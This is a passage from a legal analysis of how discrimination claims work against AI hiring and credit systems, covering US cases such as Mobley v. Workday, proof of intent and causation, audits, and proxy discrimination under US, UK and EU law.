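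Changing one factor at a time reveals no but-for cause of Carla's rejection, yet without the two deductions she would have scored 64 and advanced. Under Title VII she can argue that her sex was a motivating factor. The company would then have to make the awkward argument that it would have rejected her anyway because of her age.

Her age claim is harder to prove because the motivating-factor rule does not cover it. In *Gross v. FBL Financial Services* (2009), the Supreme Court held that the Age Discrimination in Employment Act requires but-for cause and that the burden of persuasion never shifts to the employer. Carla's claim fails if that test is applied literally. An investigator should therefore change traits in combination as well as singly, at least to find out what happened, and her lawyer would have to argue that one unlawful deduction should not excuse another.

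The Court reached the same result for Section 1981 in *Comcast Corp. v. National Association of African American-Owned Media* (2020). That law, which dates from 1866, forbids race discrimination in making contracts, so it also protects people who are not employees, such as freelancers and borrowers. A claimant must allege but-for cause from the start and eventually prove it. The Supreme Court has not settled the standard for private disability claims, but several appeals courts require but-for cause for those too.

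A claimant with access to the system should try to prove but-for cause under any statute, because a result like Ana's satisfies both standards and makes full remedies available.

### Building a case without the rule or a copy

Most rejected applicants will have neither the code nor a copy of the model, at least at first. The three-step method suits them when the system is a trained model or a language model, because they can make the first showing without knowing how the system works. The method is weakest when they have no good comparator. The software may have ranked thousands of people, but applicants usually can't see the others' files.

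The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia, considered a claim without a clear comparator in *Smith v. Lockheed-Martin* (2011). The company had fired a white supervisor for passing on a racist email but had been more lenient with Black employees who sent racist emails about white people. The comparison was doubtful because those employees were not supervisors. The court still let his claim go forward, partly because the managers who decided on discipline had used a spreadsheet that listed each employee's race. It held that a claimant can reach trial with a "convincing mosaic" of circumstantial evidence that would let a jury infer discrimination.

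The same court went further in December 2025. In *Ismael v. Roundtree*, a deputy sheriff of Iraqi origin alleged that his department had fired him for complaining about discrimination. The department said it fired him for misusing a patrol car to look for work with another police force. The trial judge ruled against him because he had not proved that this reason was a pretext, and the appeals court reversed. As Constangy's *The erosion of McDonnell Douglas* explains, the judge should also have weighed the timing of the dismissal, inconsistencies in the department's explanations, departures from normal procedure, and the treatment of other employees.

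Lawyers disagree about how widely courts accept this approach, but the conflict between appeals courts is smaller than it looks. In *Ortiz v. Werner Enterprises* (2016), the Seventh Circuit rejected the mosaic as a separate legal test, which Employment Law Worldview, a legal blog, sees as creating the conflict. The court still told judges to consider the evidence as a whole, and according to Constangy, the *Ismael* panel also regarded the phrase as shorthand for doing that.

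Weighing all the evidence together suits commercial products that combine several kinds of software, because the evidence tends to be scattered. In the warehouse company's case, it might include a vendor's email noting that women score lower, a training label based on the choices of managers who preferred men, a cutoff that the company raised the week after women began to pass, and a few paired files that came out differently. None of these would be enough alone, so an investigator who discards each one for being insufficient will be left with no evidence. The appeals court found roughly this mistake in *Ismael*.

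In the pattern-or-practice route used in *Teamsters*, the government or a group of claimants suing together tries to show that discrimination was the company's regular practice rather than a series of isolated incidents. If they succeed, the court presumes that each rejected member of the group was a victim, and the employer has to show that it rejected that person for a lawful reason. Someone suing alone generally cannot use this route. Mays and Biggerman (2026), in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, cite a Fifth Circuit decision that refused it for individual claims.

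AI decision systems could make such cases easier to bring. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court refused to let about 1.5 million women sue together over pay and promotion, largely because thousands of local managers had made the decisions at their own discretion. The Court contrasted that with a biased testing procedure used across a company, which could tie the claims together. A single model that scores every application is much closer to such a procedure. Plaintiffs would still have to prove intent, and a deployer that uses different versions of the model or local cutoffs could still argue that the claims have too little in common.

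### Claimants from majority groups

Until June 2025, some courts required claimants from majority groups to show more at the first step. Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman, had lost a promotion to a lesbian candidate and then her existing post to a gay man. The Sixth Circuit accepted that her first showing would ordinarily have been enough, but because she was heterosexual, it also required "background circumstances" suggesting that her employer was unusual in discriminating against the majority. She could have met this requirement by showing that a gay person made the decision or by producing statistics, but she had done neither.

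The Supreme Court unanimously struck down this requirement in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025). The Court stressed that Title VII protects "any individual" (FindLaw, 2025), so the same standard of proof applies to everyone. It sent the case back without deciding whether Ames's employer had discriminated against her.

Justice Thomas wrote in a concurrence that the old rule had forced judges to decide who the majority was. Women outnumber men nationally but not in some counties, and one court had applied the rule to a white man in Washington, D.C., while acknowledging that white people were a minority there. An auditor no longer has to decide who the majority is for Title VII purposes. But an auditor who checks only for lower scores among women and racial minorities will miss violations, because a system that takes five points off every man's score is in the same legal position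 as one that takes five points off every woman's.

### The dispute over McDonnell Douglas

Some judges want the Supreme Court to go beyond *Ames* and abandon the three steps. Justice Thomas (2025) made the fullest case for reconsidering them in a dissent, which Justice Gorsuch joined, from the Court's decision not to hear *Hittle v. City of Stockton*. He first argues that the steps have no basis in the text of Title VII and that the Court made them up "out of whole cloth".

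His more practical complaint is that courts now use the steps mainly at summary judgment, when a judge can end a case before trial if no reasonable jury could find for the other side. The Court designed them to help a judge decide a case at trial, because Title VII did not provide for juries until 1991. At summary judgment, a claimant only has to show that there is a real factual dispute. Yet the steps are worded as if she must "establish" a first showing and then prove pretext, and some courts require her to do so. Thomas also objects that some courts treat the steps as the only way to prove discrimination and may overlook evidence that doesn't fit them.

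For example, the city of Stockton, California, dismissed its fire chief, Ronald Hittle, a Christian, after an investigator listed attending a religious event on city time among his most serious acts of misconduct. He lost because the lower courts thought he had not shown that the city's reasons were a pretext. But one of those reasons openly mentioned religion, so it was odd to ask whether it concealed the real reason.

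Thomas quotes more than a dozen opinions by lower-court judges who share his view, including one in which Brett Kavanaugh, before he joined the Supreme Court, called the first showing "a largely unnecessary sideshow". Mays and Biggerman, who represent a dismissed housing authority employee named William Shelton, add that a claimant should not have to disprove the employer's reason, because Title VII recognizes that a decision can have more than one. They count six appeals courts that require claimants to disprove the employer's reason and six that do not. The count deserves some caution because it comes from an advocate's brief and lists the Eleventh Circuit among the courts that require disproof, although *Ismael* had held otherwise a few months earlier.

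One reply to these complaints is that they concern misuse of the framework, since a judge who follows the Supreme Court's instructions will not treat the steps as a checklist. Another is that overturning the framework could disrupt decades of case law, including under the age and disability statutes, a concern among scholars and lawyers that Bloomberg Government's *Workers Chip Away at Decades-Old Workplace Bias Test in Courts* reports. The first reply seems right about the doctrine but doesn't explain why so many judges have misapplied it for fifty years.

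Unusually, two conservative justices and many workers' lawyers are on the same side of this dispute, and employers probably have the most to lose. The Employer Handbook's *Two Judges Just Volunteered to Kill a 50-Year-Old Discrimination Standard* (2026) says that dropping the steps would make it harder for employers to win before trial. It was prompted by an August 2026 Fifth Circuit ruling against a man fired after two audits found the same violation. The panel was bound by precedent and refused his request to abandon the framework, but two of its three judges, including the chief judge, wrote separately that they would welcome a case in which to overturn it. His case was a poor one for that challenge because he had no comparators and little evidence beyond his impression that the company treated colleagues of another race better.

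So far the Supreme Court has avoided the issue. On January 12, 2026, it declined to hear *Licinio v. New York*, without comment or dissent. In May it declined to consider the "continued viability" of the *McDonnell Douglas* framework, as Mealey's *High Court Rejects Cases On Union Authority, McDonnell Douglas, DEI Bias, More* (2026) reported. In petition No. 25-1354, Shelton asks the justices to overrule *McDonnell Douglas* or at least to say that claimants need not disprove the employer's reason. The justices were due to consider the petition on September 28, 2026, according to Law360's *Justices Get Chance To Tackle Growing Criticism Of Bias Test*, and anyone planning a claim should check its docket. In October they declined another request to revisit the framework, from a Black career counselor (Law360, *Justices Won't Take Up Fired Black Counselor's Bias Suit*). A refusal to hear a case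 leaves the law unchanged and does not mean that the justices approve of it.

### What an audit built on the three steps would lose

If an auditor designed a review of the warehouse company's system around the three McDonnell Douglas steps and the Supreme Court then dropped that framework, most of her work would still be useful. In *Potential Castaway Part 2 The McDonnell Douglas Doctrine*, the law firm Barnes & Thornburg expects the parties to request the same documents and ask the same questions, and to argue differently only at summary judgment. A false explanation would still be evidence of discrimination, and so would the fact that a man with the same file advanced.

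Without the framework, she would no longer win automatically when an employer offers no answer to the first step, as she does under *Burdine*. A jury would weigh the employer's silence as one more fact. This rarely matters with human managers, who can nearly always think of a reason. It could matter more with a deployer that has bought an opaque model and can't explain a particular score. An auditor working under UK or EU law would be unaffected, because legislation there sets the rules for shifting the burden of proof.

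The change might even improve her audit. If she closes each file once she finds that the company's explanation is true, she will clear the system in Ana's case, because Ana did lack a forklift license and would have advanced with one. Even under current law, she shouldn't stop there. She should also rerun every rejected file with the trait changed, whether or not the explanation is true.

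## Deciding whose intent counts when software makes the decision

Ana's rerun showed that she would have advanced if her file had recorded her as a man. If a programmer wrote the five-point deduction into the warehouse company's rules, the company has little left to argue. Now suppose nobody wrote the deduction. A vendor trained a model on the company's hiring records from a decade when its managers preferred men, and the model scores women about five points lower. Those managers have retired, and the present staff don't know the deduction exists. The rerun gives the same result in both cases, but American law may treat them very differently, because a treatment claim requires intent and in the second case it is hard to find anyone who had it.

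Kim and Eisler (2026), in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, point out that investigators can measure an algorithm's biases under controlled conditions, which is nearly impossible with a human gatekeeper. These measurements make causation easier to prove but do little to prove intent. Federal help now depends on intent too, as Seyfarth expects the EEOC to prioritize charges of intentional discrimination that mention AI.

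### Mobley v. Workday

The leading case is against a software vendor, Workday. Derek Mobley is a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression. He graduated in 1995 from Morehouse College, a historically Black college for men. Since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's screening software, and he says that all of them rejected him. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., 55 minutes after he applied. Another was for a job at Hewlett Packard with much the same requirements as the work he was already doing there as a contractor. He sued Workday in 2023, alleging both disparate treatment and disparate impact.

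In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin let the disparate impact claims proceed but dismissed the claims of intentional race and age discrimination. On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and asks whether they plausibly amount to a violation.

Judge Lin dismissed Mobley's intentional discrimination claims because he had alleged no specific facts suggesting that Workday intended its tools to discriminate. She did accept that he was plausibly qualified, and that the tools could plausibly infer his race and age from his college and graduation year. Mobley argued that Workday knew about the tools' effects, but Lin, following Ninth Circuit precedent, ruled that awareness of a policy's harm to a protected group is not enough to show intent. Mobley can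 ask to restore the claims if discovery turns up evidence of intent.

With a human screener, these two questions would not have been separate. A recruiter who notices that an applicant went to Morehouse and rejects him for it has both perceived his race and deliberately acted on it. In Mobley's case, the software may have detected his race, but any intent had to come from people at Workday.

Workday also argued that the employment statutes did not cover it because it was only a software vendor. But those statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Lin held that an outside company can be liable as an agent if employers delegate one of their traditional functions to it, such as rejecting applicants. She contrasted Workday with the maker of a spreadsheet program, since an employer that uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by birth date and then rejects everyone over forty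 has made that decision itself.

At the hearing, the court had asked about a vendor that knows its tool screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college but doesn't tell the employers who use it. Workday's lawyer acknowledged that a claim of intentional discrimination would be viable only if the employer knew. Lin concluded that, without agency liability, apparently nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination in that situation.

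Agency liability closes that gap because the vendor in the example knows what it is doing. It would not help Ana if the vendor were as ignorant as the warehouse company. Mobley's disparate treatment claim failed for a similar reason in the same order. He could sue Workday as an agent, but he had no facts about what Workday intended.

The rulings of 2026 have mostly made it easier to sue vendors and have not restored Mobley's intent claim. In March, Lin confirmed that job applicants can bring impact claims under the federal age statute, according to Bussing's *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*. In July, she refused to let Workday appeal that point immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* page. On June 22, she held that Workday can be directly liable under California law for its own part in screening, whether or not its customers are liable. The claims Mobley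 himself is proceeding on are all for disparate impact, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*.

On November 10, Workday asked the court to refuse class certification and to break up a group of more than 15,000 people who have joined the age claim. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) quotes the company describing itself as a vendor that "made none of the decisions". Workday says recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject. It adds that the plaintiffs describe the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This would be a good argument if it compared rejection rates, but most job applications end in rejection or silence anyway. The court will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

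### Harper v. Sirius XM

Arshon Harper instead sued the deployer, the broadcaster Sirius XM, which used screening software from a vendor called iCIMS. He applied for about 150 jobs there. Metz Lewis' *The Monday Coffee Brief* (2026) reports that he alleges he was rejected for all of them, while National Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence Bias* (2025) reports all but one. He alleges that the software used schools, zip codes and work histories that can stand in for race, and that it carried over the bias in past hiring decisions.

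The plaintiff suing Sirius XM claims both disparate impact and disparate treatment. According to Fisher Phillips' *Another Employer Faces AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit*, the treatment claim is that Sirius XM discriminated intentionally in the design or use of the tool. Suing the employer avoids the argument over agency, but he must still prove intent. Under the reasoning in *Mobley*, he would need facts about what people at Sirius XM knew and wanted. His Section 1981 claim depends entirely on proving intent, because the Supreme Court held in 1982 that the statute covers only intentional discrimination.

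No court has ruled on these allegations, as far as the public record shows. Sirius XM asked for judgment on the pleadings in January 2026, and the parties finished their written arguments on March 12, according to the docket on PacerMonitor. In mid-August, Metz Lewis still described the case as pending, with no findings of fact. The firm also described Harper as representing himself. He did when he filed, but he has had lawyers since autumn 2025. One of them, Roderick Cooks, also represents Mobley in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*, according to Clearinghouse's case history.

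### Treating the system's reasons as the deployer's own

Lawyers could try to avoid this problem by attributing the system's decision to the company. A corporation has no mind either, and courts routinely attribute its managers' motives to it. If the warehouse company tells Ana it rejected her because she scored 57, it has made the score its reason, and the score was five points lower because she is a woman. *Manhart* gives this argument some support, since the pension fund's mortality table discriminated whether or not its managers were hostile to women.

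But those managers knew that the table used sex. A recruiter who sees only a score is closer to the decision-maker in *Raytheon v. Hernandez* (2003). Raytheon refused to rehire a man who had resigned after a positive drug test, and he alleged discrimination based on his past addiction. The Supreme Court remarked in a footnote that if the person who rejected him did not know of his disability, she could not have based her decision on it.

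*Bostock* favors the opposite conclusion. Justice Gorsuch imagined an application form with a single box for anyone who is either Black or Catholic, and an employer that rejects everyone who ticks it. The employer never learns any applicant's race or religion, but it still violates Title VII because it deliberately adopted a rule that depends on them. So a company can violate Title VII without knowing that Ana is a woman, but it probably has to know that its rule takes sex into account, and the warehouse company doesn't know that.

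Companies may also deny that the system decided anything. Butzel's *AI on the Layoff List* (2026) reports that when 26 current and former Meta employees sued in July 2026, alleging that AI systems had selected them for layoffs, the company replied that people made the decisions. The next question is what those people relied on. If they simply worked down a ranked list, the company still has to defend the ranking.

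Since October 1, 2026, a Connecticut employer cannot defend itself against a discrimination claim by pointing to its use of automated technology, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). But a plaintiff who has to prove intent must still show where that intent lies.

### The biased subordinate

Courts already have a doctrine for an unbiased decision-maker who relies on information tainted by someone else's bias. Vincent Staub was a hospital technician and Army reservist whose two supervisors resented his military duties. One gave him a disciplinary warning, and the other later reported that he had violated it. The hospital's head of human resources, who did not share their hostility, reviewed his file and fired him.

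In *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), the Supreme Court held that a hospital could be liable for firing an employee even though the official who fired him was not motivated by hostility to his military service. The claimant has to show that a supervisor acted out of such hostility, that he intended his act to lead to a dismissal or similar harm, and that the act was a proximate cause of that harm, meaning that the connection was not too remote. The official's own review of the employee's file did not automatically break the connection. The case concerned a statute that protects members of the armed forces, but lower courts apply the same rule under Title VII. Lawyers call it the "cat's paw" theory, after a fable in which a monkey persuades a cat to pull chestnuts out of a fire.

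The doctrine works better when a person with a discriminatory motive is behind the software, as in the court's example of the vendor that secretly screens out graduates of Black colleges. It is harder to put the model itself in the place of the supervisors, because Staub had to show that they were hostile and meant him harm, and a model has no hostility or purpose in the ordinary sense. If the model could take their place, a recruiter who rejects Ana after a glance at her score would be like the head of human resources, and the company could not escape liability by saying that a human made the final decision.

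A case is harder if the motive belongs to people whose past decisions trained the model. Mobley alleged something like this in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* According to Judge Lin's May 2025 order, he alleged that one of Workday's tools learns which protected applicants an employer disfavors and then recommends them less often.

Suppose one of the warehouse company's managers, Frank, rejected women for years because they were women, and his decisions helped train the model that scored Ana. Frank intended to reject the earlier women, but he had probably never heard of Ana. The Court in *Staub* noted that in tort law a person intends a result if he wants it or believes it is substantially certain to follow. Frank arguably intended the later rejections too if he knew the tool was learning from his decisions, but he didn't intend them if he retired before the company bought the tool.

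The causal link is easier to test than it was in Staub's case. A vendor that has the training records can remove Frank's decisions, retrain the model and rescore Ana. If her score rises from 57 to 61, his decisions probably made the difference. Retraining can also change scores by chance, so the vendor should retrain several times both with and without his decisions.

### Continuing to use a system after an audit

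If nobody intended the deduction when the company bought the model, perhaps the company came to intend it by learning about the deduction and continuing to use the model. The main obstacle to this argument is *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979). Massachusetts ranked veterans who passed a civil service exam above everyone else who passed. Helen Feeney got the second-highest score on one exam but ranked sixth, behind five male veterans. More than 98 percent of the state's veterans were men, so the effect on women was obvious.

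The Supreme Court nevertheless upheld the preference. It held that a discriminatory purpose means choosing a policy at least partly "because of" its harm to a group, and not merely "in spite of" that harm. *Feeney* was a constitutional case, but the Ninth Circuit applies the same idea to employment statutes in the rule that defeated Mobley's disparate treatment claim. The Court said that an inevitable harm can support an inference of discriminatory purpose, but it found too little other evidence of such a purpose in Massachusetts.

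The strength of continued use as evidence of intent therefore depends on what the audit measured. If the warehouse company's audit shows only that women advance at half the rate of men, the company has learned only about the model's effect. It can say that it kept the model because the model predicts good supervisors, in spite of the effect on women, and under *Feeney* that is a good answer to a disparate treatment claim.

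An audit that reruns the same files with only the recorded sex changed can show a company that its system scores the same person lower for being a woman. *Feeney* is a poor fit for this situation, because the Massachusetts law treated female veterans the same as male ones and also disadvantaged many men who had never served. A company that keeps deducting five points from women knows that its rule depends on sex, as the department in *Manhart* did, and under *Johnson Controls* its good intentions are irrelevant. For an opaque model, showing that the company kept using it after such an audit looks like the most promising way to prove intent, although the precedents all concern rules that people could read.

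Suppose the audit report arrives on June 1. Ana was rejected in March, so the report cannot show what the company intended then. Dora, who has an identical file, applies in July and also scores 57. She can argue that the company knowingly applied a rule that kept her from getting an interview. The company could still dispute what it knew, for instance by arguing that the audit changed applicants' first names as well as their sex, or that a language model's scores vary by five points between runs anyway.

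### Doing without motive

Title VII's main hiring provision forbids refusing to hire someone "because of" sex and does not itself mention intent. If "because of" requires only causation, Ana's rerun is enough. In "Employing AI" (2018), law professor Charles Sullivan imagines an employer that hands its hiring over to an AI and considers whether selecting people by sex could be disparate treatment even if no human intended it.

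*Bostock* supports this reading less than its "change one thing at a time" test suggests. The employers in that case knew which trait they were firing people for, and the Court repeated that a difference in treatment must be intentional. Other parts of the statute also mention intent. Since 1991, Title VII claimants have been able to win compensatory and punitive damages, but only for "intentional discrimination", so Ana might prove a violation on the causal reading and still receive no more than back pay and a court order. Bea could do worse than Ana because her sex lowered her score without changing the outcome. She therefore needs the rule on motivating factors, and it is awkward to say that something "motivated" a decision if nobody had a motive.

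The causal reading would still suit AI decision systems well. Rerunning the system can test for causation, and a qualifications rule like the forklift license would be left to disparate impact law, unless someone chose the rule to keep women out. The reading is also closer to European law, under which direct discrimination does not require a motive. But it would not help under the Texas AI law, which expressly requires intent. American courts have also treated intent as part of a disparate treatment claim for half a century, and a trial judge is unlikely to drop that requirement because a model made the decision.

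Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor, has proposed that an employer's failure to audit its software for bias should provisionally establish intent. She calls this discrimination per se, after a doctrine in accident law that treats breaking certain safety rules as negligence in itself. According to OnLabor's summary, her reasoning is that the employer has a duty not to discriminate and knows more than applicants do about the software's possible disparate impact.

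Ajunwa's proposal would have helped Mobley at the stage where his treatment claim failed, before he had seen any of Workday's internal documents. It would also stop employers from benefiting by not auditing their systems. But carelessness is even further from intent than the awareness that *Feeney* found insufficient. A court also cannot tell from a missing audit whether sex affected a particular score. The warehouse company might never have audited a system that ignores sex, and a company that commissions a New York ratio audit every year might still be docking women five points. The proposal makes more sense as a reason to give plaintiffs access to an employer's files than as a reason to find the employer liable.

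### What an audit changes for the company that runs it

An audit can expose a company to larger damages if the company doesn't act on the findings. Under federal law, a jury can award punitive damages for intentional discrimination if the employer acted with malice or reckless indifference to the victim's rights. The federal age discrimination statute doubles back pay for willful violations. If an audit shows that the system takes points off a protected group, such as women, and the company keeps using it unchanged for months, the audit report would be useful evidence of either kind of fault.

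Many lawyers therefore advise companies to run audits through legal counsel. Butzel recommends this, citing a May 29, 2026 ruling in Mobley's case. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler denied the plaintiffs' request for Workday's bias tests because Workday's lawyers had curated the data and used the results to give legal advice. Workday kept that protection even though it had mentioned the tests in a public fact sheet. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that the plaintiffs did get some reports on Workday's own workforce, because Workday uses the same tools and the reports could show what it knew about disparities.

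This makes it hard to prove intent from continued use, since Dora may be unable to obtain the audit report that would prove the company's knowledge. The privilege does not cover the system itself, so if a court gives her expert access to a working copy, the expert can repeat the test. The results will show what the system does, but not what the company knew in July. If the company withholds its own test results, it generally can't rely on its careful testing as a defense.

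A company that knows about a problem can create another claim by the way it fixes it. The main warning is *Ricci v. DeStefano*, which involved New Haven's firefighters. White candidates passed the lieutenants' exam at a rate of 58 percent and Black candidates at 32 percent, a ratio well below the four-fifths threshold. The Supreme Court agreed that this was enough for an initial showing of disparate impact. The city still lost because it had no strong evidence that the exam was unrelated to the job or that the city had refused an equally good alternative. A poor ratio alone therefore does not justify a correction based on race.

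If the warehouse company's deduction is a written rule, the company can delete it, which ends the unequal treatment without considering anyone's sex. A trained model has no such line to delete, so someone may suggest adding five points to every woman's score. Suppose the deduction averages five points but varies from one to nine. A woman who lost one point would then score four points more than a man with the same file, and if he was rejected as a result, he would have a disparate treatment claim too. Since 1991, Title VII has also forbidden employers to adjust scores or use different cutoffs on employment tests because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. A court could well regard the model's score as such a test.

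Retraining is safer. The vendor could train the model with later job performance as the label instead of the old managers' choices, then rerun paired files to check that changing the recorded sex no longer changes the score. The vendor would use sex only to test the model, not to score anyone. The Court in *Ricci* said employers may consider how to make a test fair to everyone while designing it. In its June 2026 opinion, the Justice Department is more suspicious of changes meant to alter racial balance, so making the same repair for race is riskier if the company's stated target is equal pass rates. A better target is for the same file to receive the same score whatever race it signals, and the company should record that aim before it starts.

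That leaves the people the old model rejected. The company can rescore Ana without the deduction and invite her to an interview. If it has already filled every interview slot, it should add one, because withdrawing a man's invitation to make room for her would be much closer to what New Haven did.

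## Deciding when a proxy counts as the protected trait

The warehouse company's vendor might try to remove the five-point deduction by deleting the column for sex from the training records and retraining the model on the same past decisions. The new model never receives anyone's sex, but women may still score lower because other entries in their files are closely linked to sex. An entry that stands in for a protected trait in this way is called a proxy. For example, Reuters reported in 2018 that an experimental Amazon recruiting tool marked down résumés containing the word "women's" and graduates of two women's colleges.

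If an investigator changes only the recorded sex in Ana's file, her score will stay the same because the model does not read that entry. The investigator must then decide whether points she lost because of a proxy count as points lost for being a woman. The answer depends on how the proxy got into the system and how closely it matches the trait, and American and European law weigh these two facts differently.

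### Chosen, exact and learned proxies

Some companies choose a proxy on purpose. A manager who wants fewer Black applicants, and knows he can't ask about race, might tell the vendor to reject everyone from three zip codes. American lenders did something similar, known as redlining, when they refused to lend in neighborhoods where Black people lived.

A criterion can also disadvantage only people with the protected trait, whatever the company's reason for using it. If a system takes points off graduates of a college that has only ever admitted women, everyone who loses points is a woman, though most women are unaffected.

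A learned proxy usually matches the protected trait less closely. Suppose the vendor's training records cover 500 men and 500 women, and the retrained model takes five points off anyone who has both worked part-time and spent more than a year out of work. Nobody chose this combination. It applies to 360 of the women and 40 of the men, so one in ten of the people penalized is a man.

### Purpose in American law

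In the United States, using a proxy generally counts as disparate treatment when someone chooses it in order to reach the protected trait. In *Hazen Paper v. Biggins* (1993), a company had fired a 62-year-old man a few weeks before his pension would have vested at ten years' service. The Supreme Court held that acting on years of service is different from acting on age, even though the two tend to rise together, because an employer can consider one and ignore the other. It left room for a claim against an employer who assumes that people close to a pension are old and targets them for that reason. *Feeney* applied a similar rule to veteran status. Hellman (2025), in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, reads the case as treating veteran status as a proxy for sex only if the legislature chose it because of its correlation with sex.

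The official commentary in the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) now includes this idea. Under it, neutral criteria are unlawful only if they "function as proxies for protected characteristics" and are "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals based on" those characteristics. A lender that picks such a proxy to approve more Black borrowers can therefore be liable, just like one that picks it to approve fewer. The wording is nearly identical to that of a July 2025 memorandum from Attorney General Pam Bondi to federal agencies, which Hellman quotes. The memorandum gave "lived experience" and geographic targeting as examples, so it was mainly aimed at efforts to help minority applicants.

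A learned proxy will usually fall outside this rule because nobody designed it. Several commenters warned the CFPB that intent is especially hard to establish for AI-driven credit models, and the agency replied that any resulting gap was Congress's choice. It also kept a comment that credit scoring systems generally "treat all applicants objectively", which does little to help a borrower whose race the model can infer from other entries.

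That borrower could rely on the word "applied" if the lender kept using a criterion after its own tests showed that it worked as a proxy for race, though the lender would again cite *Feeney* in response. Lenders had also asked the agency to confirm that they may keep estimating applicants' race from other data to check their compliance. The agency declined, saying the subject needed more detail than it could put in a regulation.

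Some American judges have accepted a very close match between a proxy and a protected trait in place of purpose. In *McWright v. Alexander* (1992), a federal appeals court discussed rules against gray hair. A few young people have gray hair, but the court thought the fit with age was close enough to treat such a rule as one about age. That reasoning could cover the women's college, but probably not the warehouse model's combination, which misses 140 of the 500 women.

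### Exact matches in UK and EU law

Peter James and his wife were both 61 when they went to a swimming pool run by Eastleigh Borough Council. She got in free and he paid 75 pence, because the council gave free entry to people who had reached the state pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held by three votes to two that this was direct discrimination. The majority asked whether Mr James would have got in free but for his sex, and gave no weight to the fact that the council wanted to help pensioners and had nothing against men.

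British courts have since required "exact correspondence". According to *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024), this means that everyone the criterion disadvantages must have the protected trait, though the criterion need not disadvantage everyone who has it. The penalty on the women's college meets this test, but the warehouse model's combination fails because it also disadvantages the 40 men.

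The EU's Court of Justice instead asks whether a criterion has an "inextricable link" to the trait, and it has been more generous and less predictable. Parviainen (2024), in *Challenges of Direct Discrimination in Algorithmic Recruitment*, sorts the successful cases into three groups. In the first, the criterion can affect only the protected group. The classic example is *Dekker* (1990), where an employer refused to hire a pregnant woman. (The US Supreme Court decided in 1976 that leaving pregnancy out of a benefits plan was not sex discrimination, and Congress amended Title VII to reverse that.) In the second, the criterion affects the whole protected group, as in *Maruko* (2008), where a pension fund paid survivors' benefits only to spouses and same-sex couples could not marry. In the third and broadest, the criterion shuts out the protected group but also affects other people. In *Hay*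 (2013), a French bank gave extra leave and a bonus to employees who married. Opposite-sex couples in civil partnerships also missed out, but unlike same-sex couples, they could have married.

The court has also rejected a link that one might have expected. In *Jyske Finans* (2017), a Danish lender asked a Danish citizen born in Bosnia for extra identification, and the court held that country of birth does not establish ethnic origin.

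*CHEZ* (2015) shows how an imperfect proxy can still amount to direct discrimination in EU law. An electricity company had mounted its meters six or seven meters above the ground in a mostly Roma district of the Bulgarian town of Dupnitsa, but at 1.7 meters elsewhere. It said this was to prevent tampering. A shopkeeper in the district who was not Roma complained that she could not read her meter. The court held that the practice was direct discrimination if the company had introduced or kept it for reasons connected with the ethnic origin of most residents, and left the Bulgarian court to decide whether it had. One sign that it had was that the company blamed the tampering mainly on Roma. The shopkeeper could rely on the law because the measure harmed her too.

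*James* involved an exact match, though, and in *CHEZ* the court looked for ethnicity somewhere in the company's reasoning. The warehouse model offers neither.

### The argument that some algorithms discriminate directly

Most European scholars have treated algorithmic bias as indirect discrimination, a claim they consider easier to prove and better at catching proxies. Jeremias Adams-Prassl, Reuben Binns and Aislinn Kelly-Lyth challenged this view in *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2023). In Parviainen's summary, they argue that a system that uses a perfect proxy is inherently discriminatory, like the swimming pool's price list, and that a system that uses an imperfect proxy may still discriminate directly if the protected trait influenced a decision-maker's thinking, even unconsciously.

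The second claim is bolder. *Algorithmic discrimination at work* (Kelly-Lyth, 2023) points out that UK law already lets an employee bring a direct discrimination claim over a manager's implicit bias. It would be strange if Ana could bring that claim against a biased manager but not once the company had trained a model to imitate him. But courts identify this kind of discrimination by asking what went on in someone's mind. Weerts and colleagues, who include all three of these scholars, accept that the case law offers no clear test that would carry over to a machine, and they limit their own proposal to proxies with an inextricable link to the protected trait.

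Whether discrimination counts as direct or indirect largely determines whether accuracy is a defense. An employer can justify indirect discrimination by showing that it used suitable and necessary means to reach a legitimate aim. The legal scholar Philipp Hacker argues that a model's prediction task will often count as a legitimate aim, and that an accurate model will probably outperform any human alternative. Kelly-Lyth replies that a model can be accurate simply by predicting whom biased managers will promote. In a direct discrimination case, the employer can rarely use accuracy as a defense. The Court of Justice ruled against sex-based insurance premiums in *Test-Achats* (2011) even though sex helps to predict claims.

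### Testing whether a feature can stand for the trait

Weerts and colleagues divide the problem into two tests, following Tschantz's *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022). A feature, or several features together, has proxy capacity if it can stand in for the protected trait. Proxy use means that the model relies on that feature in a way that leaves someone worse off. A photograph of a face usually reveals skin color, so it has proxy capacity, but a program that processes the photograph need not use that information.

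Weerts and colleagues read the European cases as requiring more than a high probability to establish capacity. On their reading, the criterion must apply to a person because of the trait, meaning that it would not have applied otherwise. Mr James, for example, would have reached pension age if he had been a woman.

The simplest measure they propose is mutual information, which shows how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. On their scale, 0 means that the variables are independent and 1 that they are interchangeable. They tried it on records of 48,842 people from the 1994 US census. The closest match for sex was a column giving each person's relationship to the head of the household, and it scored only 0.271. But the counts behind that score look quite different:

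| Relationship recorded | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
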